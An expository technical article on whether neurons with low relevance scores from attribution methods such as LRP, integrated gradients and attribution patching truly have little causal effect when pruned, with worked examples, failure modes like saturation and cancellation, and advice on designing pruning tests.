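# Pruning as a Test of Attribution: Do Neurons with Low Relevance Have Near-Zero Causal Effect?

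## What is being tested when low-relevance neurons are pruned?

An attribution method divides responsibility for a neural network's output among its inputs or internal parts, giving each a relevance score meant to measure how much it contributed. One way to check these scores is the pruning test, which removes the parts with the lowest scores and measures how much the output changes. The scores pass if the output barely changes, while a large change means that at least some of the low-scoring parts affected the output.

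### Units and interventions

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for later layers. Within a layer, each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function, for example one that turns every negative number into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, varies with the input, while the weights are fixed after training. In networks that classify images, groups of neurons often share one set of weights, called a convolutional filter, which responds to the same small pattern wherever it occurs in the picture.

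Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list begins the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to a shared memory because layers add to its contents without overwriting them. In a standard layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. Even small models have many heads and neurons. The 1.5-billion-parameter model studied in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for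 Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) has 336 attention heads and 250,880 MLP neurons.

A unit is any removable part of a network: a neuron, a filter, an attention head, or a weight row (the weights that produce one of a layer's output numbers). To intervene on a unit, an experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces the unit's activation with a chosen value, and lets the rest of the calculation continue. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write this as do(o ← õ) in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, where o is the object and õ is its new value. Ablation is an intervention whose new value does not carry the unit's normal signal, usually because it is zero or the unit's average. Pruning permanently ablates a chosen set of units for all inputs.

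### One unit or many

Suppose a network has two neurons, *a* and *b*, and its output is

y = 2a + 0.01b.

On an input where both activations are 1, y is 2.01. Setting only *a* to zero lowers y to 0.01, so the single-unit effect of *a*, the change in the output when *a* alone is ablated, is 2. The single-unit effect of *b* is 0.01. Ablating both neurons lowers y to zero, so their joint effect is 2.01. An attribution method that divided the output between the two would naturally give *a* a score of 2 and *b* a score of 0.01, since those are the amounts they add to the sum. Pruning *b* would then barely change the output.

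An effect belongs to an input as much as to a unit. On an input where *b* has an activation of 300, ablating it takes 3 off the output. For this reason Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, average each unit's score over a set of reference samples before they rank the units, and experimenters commonly average effects in the same way. An effect also depends on what one measures at the end, which may be a logit, an error rate or a loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put all this into one definition. For a set of units S, an input x and an output measure M,

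effect of S on x = M(normal run) − M(run with S overwritten).

This is a single-unit effect if S has one member and a joint effect if it has several. The notation makes the two look alike, and in the two-neuron network they nearly are, because the joint effect there is the sum of the single-unit effects.

### Three claims in one intuition

The reasoning behind the pruning test is short. A unit whose removal changes nothing has no causal role in producing the output. A good relevance score is low for such units. So if the scores are good, an experimenter can prune the low-scored units and the output will stay as it was. This sounds close to a truism, but it runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

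- The single-unit claim: each low-scored unit has a small single-unit effect.
- The joint claim: the low-scored units together have a small joint effect.
- The no-role claim: a unit whose removal has no effect has no causal role.

A pruning test ablates many units at once, so it measures whether they have little effect jointly. A good result does not show that each unit has little effect on its own. Take y = 2a + 3c − 3d, with every activation at 1, so that y is 2. Ablating *c* alone lowers y by 3, and ablating *d* alone raises it by 3, but ablating both leaves y at 2. A method that scored *c* and *d* near zero would pass a test that removed the pair, even though it would be badly wrong about each of them.

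The joint claim also doesn't follow from the single-unit claim. If the first network had two hundred neurons like *b* instead of one, each would still have an effect of only 0.01, compared with the 2 that *a* supplies, but together they would also supply 2. A method could therefore be right that each neuron has a small effect and still fail a test that removes all two hundred at once.

Both toy networks are linear. In a trained language model, the relation between single and joint effects can be less straightforward. Mishra took 50 groups of 100 MLP neurons from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured how much the model's loss on its own reasoning text rose after removing each whole group and after removing each member alone. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 90 per cent of cases, but the members' individual effects added up to a predicted fall in loss in all 50 groups. In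 the median group, the joint effect was about a tenth the size of that sum. Mishra reads this as cancellation among neurons. That may be right, but the median single-neuron effect was only about a quarter of the smallest effect the measurement could resolve, so some of each sum may be rounding error. It is safer to conclude only that nobody could have predicted these joint effects from those single-neuron measurements.

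The no-role claim is different in kind, because it concerns what one may infer from an effect of zero. If two neurons can do the same job, removing one may change nothing even though it was doing the job. Whether the claim matters to a pruning test depends on what the relevance score measures. If relevance means how much the output would change without the neuron, a null result is enough to confirm a low score. If relevance means how much the neuron contributed, concluding from a null result that it contributed nothing assumes the no-role claim.

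### How the score and the removal effect came apart

At first there was no such ambiguity. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), wanted to find out which units of a trained network mattered, both to understand the network and to trim it. They asked how well the network does with a unit and how well without it, and defined the unit's relevance as

relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit.

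On this definition the score *is* the removal effect. Checking whether the two agree would make no sense.

Measuring relevance by this definition takes a lot of computation because it requires a complete pass through the training data for every unit. So Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate on each unit's outgoing signal, open at 1 and shut at 0, and used calculus to find how steeply the error would rise if the gate began to close. One backward sweep through the network, much like the one used in training, gives this slope for all units at once. They then estimated each unit's relevance by assuming that the slope stays constant until the gate is shut.

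Even on tiny problems, the slope and the true effect could differ a good deal. In one of Mozer and Smolensky's examples, a network had four inputs and needed only the first. The true relevance of that input was 5.36, but the estimate was 0.46. Both measures still put the other three inputs near zero, which is what matters for pruning. In a second example, one hidden unit handled a rule that covered fifteen of sixteen cases, and another handled the single exception. With the usual squared error, the estimate ranked the rule unit below the exception unit, at 0.029 against 0.033. Squared error is nearly flat where the output is close to its target, so the slope there is close to zero however much damage removing the unit would do. The rule unit was therefore a false negative, a unit with a low relevance score and a large causal effect. When Mozer and Smolensky switched to an error measure without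 that flat region, the scores became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

Their procedure removed the lowest-scored unit, retrained the network and repeated. On a sorting task that needs only two of its seven input features, it found a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas removing inputs at random would have succeeded 9.5 per cent of the time. They were also surprised by how often they could remove a hidden unit without retraining and still keep performance above the required level.

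Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), applied the same idea to single weights. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in training error when the weight is deleted, and they too found measuring this directly far too laborious. They estimated it instead from second derivatives, which describe how sharply the error curves upward around the trained network. For a weight of size u and a curvature h, the saliency is hu²/2. This estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum, so that the slope is zero, and that the error is roughly quadratic nearby. They also assumed that deleting several weights together raises the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone, and they tested this assumption. In a network for reading handwritten digits, with 2,578 free parameters, the summed saliencies predicted the real rise in error well for the first 800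 or so deletions, about 30 per cent of the total. After that, the real error climbed above the prediction. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to interactions between deleted weights, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the quadratic approximation, which gets worse once larger weights are deleted. *Second order derivatives for network pruning: Optimal Brain Surgeon* addressed the neglected interactions and argued that ignoring them often leads to the removal of the wrong weights.

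The scores in all of this work estimated the effect of removal, with varying accuracy. According to Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) in *Pruning by Explaining*, the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead meant it to explain decisions, for instance by colouring the pixels that led a network to classify an image as a cat. LRP starts from the output score and distributes it backwards layer by layer, keeping the total the same at every layer. This assigns a number to every internal unit as well as to the pixels, and Yeom and colleagues saw that these numbers could be used to choose units for pruning.

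That computation neither removes a unit nor estimates the effect of removing it. *RelP* (2025), a paper on tracing computations inside language models, defines a component's causal contribution as the expected effect of replacing its activation, and its relevance as the share that the backward redistribution assigns to it. The two are equal in a network that only adds, like the first example above. In other networks, their agreement is a hypothesis. Hatefi and colleagues state it as fact when they write that a unit whose relevance is close to zero adds nothing meaningful to the network's inference. This is true by definition if it only means that such units were assigned almost no relevance, but it could be false as a prediction about ablation, which only an intervention can settle.

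LRP scores can be negative, when a unit counts against the class in question, so the units with the lowest scores may have considerable influence on the output. Hatefi and colleagues saw this difficulty and left open whether pruning should begin with the negative units or with those near zero, making the choice a setting to optimise. The question of near-zero effects concerns the units whose scores are small in absolute value.

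The 1988 definition is still used alongside these newer scores. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores an attention head by the average rise in loss when the head is masked. For this type of score, the single-unit claim holds by construction, apart from sampling noise, so only the joint claim needs testing, whereas both claims need testing for LRP and related methods.

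Yet researchers seldom run that test on language models, according to Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They point out that pruning, circuit discovery and safety editing all assume that scores separate important components from unimportant ones, and they test this assumption by zeroing the weight rows that a method ranks as dispensable. Barez and colleagues call this property attribution faithfulness and propose measuring it by comparing scores with intervention effects across many inputs. Their protocol begins by choosing components of interest, such as those with high scores. Testing high-scoring components can reveal units that a method has overrated, but it will miss false negatives, which are at the bottom of the ranking, among the units that a pruning test removes.

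## How does a neuron get a relevance score, and when does a low score miss a real effect?

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, processes a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. That is far too many to ablate one at a time, so attribution methods score them all together, usually in one backward pass. But that pass uses only the network's current state, while ablation puts a neuron into a different state. Most of the errors described below come from that difference.

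### Activation times gradient

The simplest score follows from Mozer and Smolensky's gate. Let a be a unit's activation and g its gradient, the rate at which the output measure rises when a increases by a very small amount. Shutting the gate takes the activation from a down to 0. If the slope stays at g all the way, the output measure falls by

score = a × g.

*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) derives the same product from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its slope there, then its curvature, and so on. The paper keeps only the slope term, arguing that the remainder takes a lot of computation and that the popular ReLU function, which zeroes negative numbers, tends to keep the curvature term small.

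Researchers who study language models often replace an activation with its value on a second input instead of with zero. Kramár and colleagues, for example, run a model on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and overwrite one activation with its value from the same prompt about Beijing. This is activation patching. Its cheap approximation, attribution patching, multiplies the change in activation by the gradient:

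score = (a − a′) × g,

where a′ is the replacement value. (Kramár and colleagues subtract in the other order, which only flips the sign.) Setting a′ to zero gives back activation times gradient. Two forward runs and one backward sweep yield a score for every unit. For an attention head, whose activation is a list of numbers, one adds up the products.

A score of zero can arise in two ways. If a equals a′, the score correctly predicts that the patch has no effect, because the patch overwrites a value with itself. But pruning the neuron may still have an effect. A neuron that responds equally to Barcelona and Beijing, and supplies something that both answers need, scores zero in the patching experiment, yet removing it could do a lot of damage. If instead g is zero, the score shows only that a very small change in the unit has no effect. The score equals the single-unit effect exactly when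 the output measure changes linearly as the activation moves from a to a′.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP's backward redistribution follows a rule of proportion. Suppose neuron *i* has activation a_i and connects to neuron *j* in the next layer through a weight w_ij. It sends *j* the amount z_ij = a_i × w_ij, and *j* receives the total z_j from all its inputs. If *j* already has relevance R_j, then Hatefi and colleagues give *i* its proportional share,

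R(i from j) = z_ij / z_j × R_j,

and *i*'s relevance is the sum of these amounts over every *j* that it feeds. The shares z_ij / z_j add up to 1, which is what keeps the total constant between layers, a property called conservation.

Two neurons with activations p = 1 and q = 2 feed a third neuron, h = max(0, 3p − q), and the output is y = 2h. Then h is 1 and y is 2, so h receives all 2 units of relevance. The total input to h is 1, to which p contributes 3 and q contributes −2. Their relevances are therefore 3/1 × 2 = 6 and −2/1 × 2 = −4, which add up to h's relevance of 2. Activation times gradient gives the same values because, as *RelP* points out, the basic LRP rule for linear layers is equivalent to multiplying by the gradient.

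Removing *q* raises h to 3 and y to 6, so the effect of *q* is −4, which matches its score. Removing *p* lowers the sum 3p − q to −2, but h cannot fall below zero, so the output drops by only 2, although the score of *p* is 6. LRP is certain to match the effect of removing a single unit only if everything between that unit and the output is linear and no layer adds a constant, because the rule would distribute the constant as well. A unit scores zero when no relevance is passed back to it, or when positive and negative shares from different later neurons cancel.

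LRP has several variants, so two researchers can apply it to the same neuron and get different scores. One variant adds a small number to the denominator to reduce noise, and another favours positive contributions. An experimenter may also use different rules in different parts of the network.

### Integrating along a path

A gradient at one point can greatly understate an input's effect. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a function rises from 0 to 0.993 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but it nearly levels off, so its slope at 1 is only 0.034. Activation times gradient would give the input a score of 0.034, even though the input is responsible for the whole rise.

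Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the slope over the whole route from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Here F is the network's output and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, this gives the full 0.993. The scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The first factor makes the score zero for any input that equals its baseline, however the network uses it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) mentions this problem for an image of a blackbird scored against a black baseline, where the black pixels get a score of zero.

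*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extended the method to hidden neurons. As the input travels from the baseline to x, a hidden neuron's activation h changes too. Its conductance adds up each small change in h, multiplied by the gradient at that moment:

conductance = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h × dh/dt dt.

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that computing conductance is equivalent to integrating gradients over the hidden layer. A neuron has zero conductance if its activation stays constant along the integration path, if the output doesn't respond to changes in its activation there, or if its positive and negative contributions along the path cancel.

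The integral exactly equals the effect of ablating a single unit, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, if only that unit moves to its replacement value while everything before it and beside it stays fixed. But this takes several gradient computations for every unit. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate that it takes about 25 days of GPU time per task for the attention heads of models with 8 billion parameters or more. Integrated gradients and conductance need less computation because they move all units together, but then they generally match ablation only if the units' contributions are additive.

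Suppose that y = a × b and both activations are 1. Removing either unit takes y to zero, so each has a single-unit effect of 1. On the joint path from zero, each scores ½. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to the output, which is 1, so they can't both match the effects, which add up to 2. LRP's conservation rule imposes the same constraint. Whenever the single-unit effects don't add up to the output, no method whose scores must add up to the output can match all of them.

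### LRP rules inside attribution patching

*RelP* combines the two approaches. LRP writes a unit's relevance as its activation times a propagation coefficient ρ, which plays the part that the gradient plays in the first formula. *RelP* puts ρ into attribution patching:

score = (a − a′) × ρ.

LRP still takes two forward runs and one backward sweep, but it handles nonlinear steps differently. Many language models use an activation function called GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. The LRP rule holds this factor constant. This replaces the slope of the curve at x with the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point on the curve, which is the right slope for predicting what happens when x goes to zero. Where a layer multiplies two signals together, another rule halves the gradient to avoid counting the pair's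 relevance twice. In the example y = a × b, each unit would again get ½.

The paper tested the scores on indirect object identification, a task in which a model reads something like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a book to" and should continue with "Tom". Over 100 pairs of prompts, it correlated each method's scores with the effects measured by activation patching. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with *RelP*. For those of GPT-2 Small, the correlations were 0.195 and 0.992. *RelP* brought less improvement for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 Small the correlation fell from 0.979 to 0.962. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model was the hardest case, with a *RelP* correlation of only 0.622 for MLP outputs.

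These are big improvements, but they are only indirect evidence about the pruning test. The correlations are for the outputs of whole layers, not individual neurons. A few large effects can also dominate a correlation, so a method could reach 0.95 and still give near-zero scores to some units with sizeable effects.

### Lowest, or closest to zero?

Pruning the least relevant neuron first can mean starting with the lowest score or with the score closest to zero. In the LRP example above, *q* had a score of −4 because it lowered the output. If the network also had a third neuron with a score of 0.01, starting with the lowest score would remove *q* and triple the output from 2 to 6, while starting with the score closest to zero would remove the third neuron and barely change the output.

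The better pruning order depends on the aim. If the aim is to recognise corgis accurately, removing neurons that respond to cats, and so count against "corgi", may not reduce accuracy and might even raise it. If the aim is to check that low-scored units have little effect, only removing the units with scores nearest zero first makes sense. Hatefi and colleagues treated the choice as a setting to tune, and got their highest pruning rates by computing both positive and negative relevance and then removing the near-zero units first. The earlier LRP rule of Yeom and colleagues leaves out opposing contributions, so it produces only positive scores and the two orders are the same.

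Averaging scores across reference samples can also hide a real effect. A neuron that scores +5 on half of the samples and −5 on the other half has an average of zero, even if removing it would change the output by 5 on every sample. Hatefi and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging, so this neuron still scores zero, whereas Kramár and colleagues take it before averaging, which would give the neuron a score of 5.

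### Where the gradient is flat

Some false negatives occur however scores are signed or averaged, even when no other unit does the same job. Change the LRP example slightly, so that h = max(0, 3p − 2q), with p = 1, q = 2 and y = 2h as before. Then 3p − 2q is −1, so h and y are both zero. Small changes in *q* leave h at zero, so the gradient is zero, and LRP has no output to distribute. Both methods therefore give *q* a score of zero, but removing *q* raises y to 6. Integrated gradients also misses the effect if *p* and *q* increase from zero in proportion, because h is zero along the whole path. It would detect the effect if *q* changed while *p* stayed fixed.

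Researchers call this saturation. It occurs when the unit feeds into a function that is flat at the current point but not everywhere. Kramár and colleagues found it mainly in attention. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing a query from the current position with a key from that token, and the softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. When a single key changes, its token's weight follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

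Suppose a token leads its rivals by 6 in this comparison, and patching its key would change the lead to −2. The attention weight would fall by 0.878, from 0.998 to 0.119. But the slope at a lead of 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 8 × 0.0025, about 0.02. If the output depends linearly on the attention weight, the key's score is about 44 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax with the patched key or query, then multiplying the actual change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, this recovers the whole 0.878. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, the fix accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among attention units.

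Integrated gradients is the other common remedy. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version that averages the gradient as the whole input moves between the two prompts. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that attribution patching with a single-point gradient was anti-correlated with the measured effects of patching once a small transformer had finished training. Mozer and Smolensky had a similar problem with squared error, which was also flat where the network did well.

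Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises further downstream than either the unit or the function it feeds. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response to that neuron. The second was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add the network's curvature to the estimate,

effect ≈ slope term + curvature term,

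and use the ratio of the two terms, ignoring signs, as a warning. When the curvature term rivals the slope term, the slope alone is not to be trusted.

Zhang and Wang give a real example of a false negative. In GPT-2 on indirect object identification, a layer 4 attention head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest effect under activation patching. Attribution patching understated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The head's warning ratio was 1.32, well above their recommended threshold of 0.3. In tests on a smaller Pythia model, that threshold caught 89 per cent of the components whose scores were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the components it flagged had errors that large.

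When saturation is strong, the warning is more useful than the correction. For the attention weight that falls by 0.878, the slope term is 0.020 and the curvature term is 0.079. Their ratio of 4 clearly indicates a poor estimate, but their sum is only about a ninth of the real fall. Taking several smaller steps improves the estimate, but the computation required starts to approach that of integrated gradients. Zhang and Wang also left the repairs of Kramár and colleagues out of their main comparison because those apply to finer-grained units, so the claim that local fixes fall short has not been tested directly against recomputing the softmax.

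Gradient scores are rather more reliable for pruning MLP neurons than for pruning attention. Both teams found that gradients work best when they score a neuron's value after its activation function, which is the value that pruning removes. Zhang and Wang's correction cut the error by 56 to 67 per cent for neurons scored before the function, but by only 2 to 7 per cent for those scored after it. They took this as a sign that the network's response to the value after the function is already close to linear.

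### Where effects cancel

A unit in a transformer can affect the output directly and indirectly. Its direct effect is how much its write to the residual stream changes the output when all later units are held fixed. Its indirect effect comes from later layers, which read what it wrote and change their own outputs as a result. Ablating the unit while later units are free to change measures the total effect, which is the sum of the two.

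Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. The direct effect is easy to estimate, but the indirect effect passes through more nonlinear steps, and a gradient might put it at −9.99, an error of 11 per cent. The estimated total is then 0.01, an error of 99 per cent. The error is so much larger in the total because the two effects nearly cancel.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation. It repeats the backward sweep once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of the scores and divides by one less than the number of layers, because the sweep that blocks the unit's own layer always gives zero. Suppose a model has 21 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of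 10, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 19 sweeps gives 0.01. The combined score is 10.19 / 20, or about 0.51, which is no longer near zero, though it is not an accurate estimate of the true effect.

To check whether cancellation caused the false negatives, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three worst false negatives that GradDrop had corrected among Pythia-12B's neurons. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among all neurons with any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well, since a direct effect 12 times the total requires an indirect effect that cancels most of it. The third does not, because that neuron had no direct effect to cancel. Different indirect effects can also cancel one another, as the team's gradient analysis allows, but the ratio provides no evidence of this. The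 sample is also small, with only three neurons tested on one pair of prompts.

This kind of cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop, and they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when scores are averaged this way. This is reassuring for pruning, which normally uses averaged scores. Neither fix rules out false negatives, so the team also provides a statistical bound on the size of any that remain.

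Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found a related omission in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, which studies circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out particular tasks. They scored the connections between units of GPT-2 Small by attribution patching. Keeping only about the top 6 per cent removed some of the S-inhibition heads, which the model partly relies on for indirect object identification. These heads stop later heads from copying the wrong name, so their effect depends on other heads. They then used the scores only for a first cut that kept more connections, followed by a slower method that learns which of those to keep. At the same final size, this hybrid retained four S-inhibition heads. Its circuits favoured the right name over the wrong one by 3.42 logits, against 3.13 for attribution patching alone, but took 1,579 seconds to find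 instead of 4.

Gu and colleagues say that the heads score low because their importance is cooperative. That is plausible, but they did not ablate each head's connections one at a time. The scores may therefore understate real single-unit effects, as in saturation, or each connection may have a small effect on its own while the group has a large one. Only the first case would be a false negative in the sense used here.

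### Neurons that act through normalisation

The most natural way of scoring neurons completely misses an effect that some of them have. Just before a transformer computes its logits, LayerNorm subtracts the residual stream's mean and divides the stream by its standard deviation. A neuron can therefore alter every logit by changing that standard deviation, even if the direction it writes in has no direct effect on any logit.

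Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a group of final-layer neurons that do this, called entropy neurons. Their output weights are unusually large, which is surprising because training penalises large weights and these neurons have little direct effect on the logits. Their output lies almost entirely in directions that the final conversion from stream to logits ignores. When such a neuron is active, the stream grows, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and shrinks all the logits together. This spreads the model's probabilities more evenly, making it less confident, usually without changing its top prediction.

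A stream with two parts, *u* = 3 and *v* = 4, illustrates how this affects the scores. A simplified LayerNorm divides each part by the stream's length, √(*u*² + *v*²) = 5. The only logit is the normalized *u*, so it equals 3/5, or 0.6. Removing *v* reduces the length to 3 and raises the logit to 1.

| Part removed | Single-unit effect | Activation × gradient | LRP with the divisor held constant |
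|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| v | −0.4 | −0.384 | 0 |

The gradient score is too low for *u* but nearly right for *v*. The two scores sum to zero, although the logit is 0.6. The LRP rule for LayerNorm is designed to prevent this kind of collapse. *RelP* uses this rule, which treats the divisor as a constant. The rule scores *u* exactly right but gives *v* a score of zero. It restores conservation, but it also guarantees a low score for any neuron that works mainly through the divisor. *RelP*'s correlations for whole layers would not reveal this error.

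Stolfo and colleagues measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small. They set each of six entropy neurons to its average value over 25,600 tokens of web text and recorded the change in loss, once normally and once with LayerNorm's divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor made a substantial difference for the entropy neurons but no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect, measured with the divisor frozen, was only a small fraction of the total. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

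Whether a pruning test detects the effect of entropy neurons depends on how it measures the model's output. One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small is especially active when text repeats and the model could easily become overconfident. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level cut the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by up to 70 per cent. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents large losses where the model is confidently wrong. If a test measured only how often the top prediction is correct, removing this neuron could change the result very little and confirm a relevance score of zero.

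## How is a pruning test run, and which choices can change its result?

An entropy neuron can pass or fail a pruning test depending on the output measure. The experimenter's choice of reference samples, removal order, and replacement value for removed activations can also change the result, as can retraining the network afterwards.

### Ranking and removing

Eswar and colleagues, who zero weight rows, run a simple version of the test on language models. It has five steps:

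1. Choose the units. They took every row in the attention and MLP layers, which came to 1,376,256 in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. They left out the embedding and output layers, where each row belongs to one token in the vocabulary, because zeroing such a row deletes a token.
2. Choose reference samples and average each unit's score over them. They used 128 samples of Wikipedia text, each at most 128 tokens long.
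3. Rank the units. They put the rows of all layers into one list.
4. Remove a growing share of the units, least-relevant-first. Then go back to the intact network and do the same most-relevant-first. They went up to 90 per cent in steps of 5.
5. Measure the damage at each step on fresh text, and plot one curve for each order.

The number of reference samples has some effect on the result. When Eswar and colleagues increased it from 8 to 128, the perplexity after removing the bottom 30 per cent fell from 1,092 to 830 with LRP scores and from 123 to 98 with integrated gradients.

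Plotting the whole curve is important because damage can set in suddenly. Mishra found that reasoning accuracy stayed close to its original level as attention heads were removed, then dropped sharply. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the drop was so steep that a coarse sweep skipped over it, and Mishra had to go back and remove heads one at a time. A test that removed only one fixed share of heads could fall on either side of the drop.

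Eswar and colleagues summarise the two curves by the gap between them:

gap at k = perplexity without the top k% − perplexity without the bottom k%.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a network with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of 7.39. Suppose this network has four units, and removing them one at a time raises the loss by 0.01, 0.02, 0.5 and 1.5. With k at 25, each run removes one unit. One method scores the 0.01 unit lowest and the 0.5 unit highest. Perplexity is 12.18 after removing its highest-scored unit and 7.46 after removing its lowest, a gap of 4.72. A second method scores the 0.5 unit lowest and the 1.5 unit highest, so its perplexities are 33.12 and 12.18, a gap of 20.93. The second method does much better on this test, even though its lowest-scored unit has a considerable effect.

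Something similar happened in LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30 per cent of rows removed. LRP had a gap of 8.32 million, against 1.40 million for integrated gradients, but removing its low-scored rows did far more damage, giving a perplexity of 830 against 98. Subtracting 830 or 98 from millions barely changes the result, so the gap mostly measures how well a method finds important rows. Subtracting the logarithms of the perplexities, which compares average losses, reverses the order, giving 9.2 for LRP and 9.6 for integrated gradients. The least-relevant-first curve by itself is a better test of whether low-scored units have near-zero effects.

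### Random controls

Removing low-scored units may do little damage simply because removing almost any set of that size does little damage. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, removed between a quarter and three quarters of the hidden units in the last MLP of DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer that classifies images. Accuracy was 84.62 per cent for the intact network and at least 83.2 per cent when the units were removed at random, so passing a pruning test in that layer would not be evidence that a method's scores are informative. But in LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing a random 30 per cent of rows raised perplexity to several hundred thousand, so a perplexity of 98 with score-based pruning is good evidence that the scores contain information.

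A few random draws may not be enough. In a preliminary check, Mishra ablated three randomly chosen early-layer heads, one at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with one head ablated, rose by 1.8 with another, and fell by 45.4 with the third. The average loss was 14.9 points, which is not close to any of the three results.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) picked the five heads in GPT-2 Small whose individual ablation did the most damage on a task of repeating a word sequence, and compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads. On fresh examples, ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The average for the random sets was 0.029, with 90 per cent of them between −0.033 and 0.113, and no set reached the chosen heads' average. To support the claim that low-scored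 units have little effect, ablating them must do less damage than ablating most random sets. This test also needs fresh examples, since a unit may have scored low on the reference samples only by chance.

A method can outperform random removal by finding unimportant layers, even if it ranks the units inside them no better than chance. To rule this out, an experimenter removes as many units from each layer as the method did, but picks them at random. Huang's layer-matched draws averaged 0.051, so the choice of layers did not explain the large effects of the five heads.

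The way LRP spreads its removals across layers may fully explain why it beat plain random removal in LLaMA-3.1-8B. When Eswar and colleagues kept LRP's number of removals in each layer but chose the rows at random, perplexity was 459, which is better than the 830 from LRP's own choice of rows. The same control for integrated gradients gave 1,301, against 98 for the real ranking. They use these controls to judge a ranking that combines the two methods, which reached 66, but the LRP control also suggests that LRP's choice of rows within layers made things worse.

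### Rescoring and retraining

The test above is one-shot, since it scores the units only once, on the intact network. Yeom and colleagues prune iteratively. They score the units, remove a few of the least relevant, and fine-tune the network if desired. They repeat these steps, rescoring the remaining units each time, until the network is small enough or its performance has dropped too far.

Rescoring matters when the effect of one unit depends on whether another is present. If either of two neurons is enough to preserve the output, removing just one has no effect. A method that scores units by their individual effects will rank both at the bottom, and one-shot removal will take out both and ruin the output. With rescoring, the remaining neuron's score rises sharply once the other is removed, so it stays in the network. In a small image classifier, Asiaee pruned half the units of one layer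 and measured how often the smaller network still agreed with the original when activations from one input were swapped into another. Recomputing the scores during pruning raised agreement from 58.4 to 61.4 per cent.

Rescoring is therefore useful for making a network smaller. But it is too lenient as a test of the original scores, because most removals follow scores that the method computed after earlier removals had changed the network.

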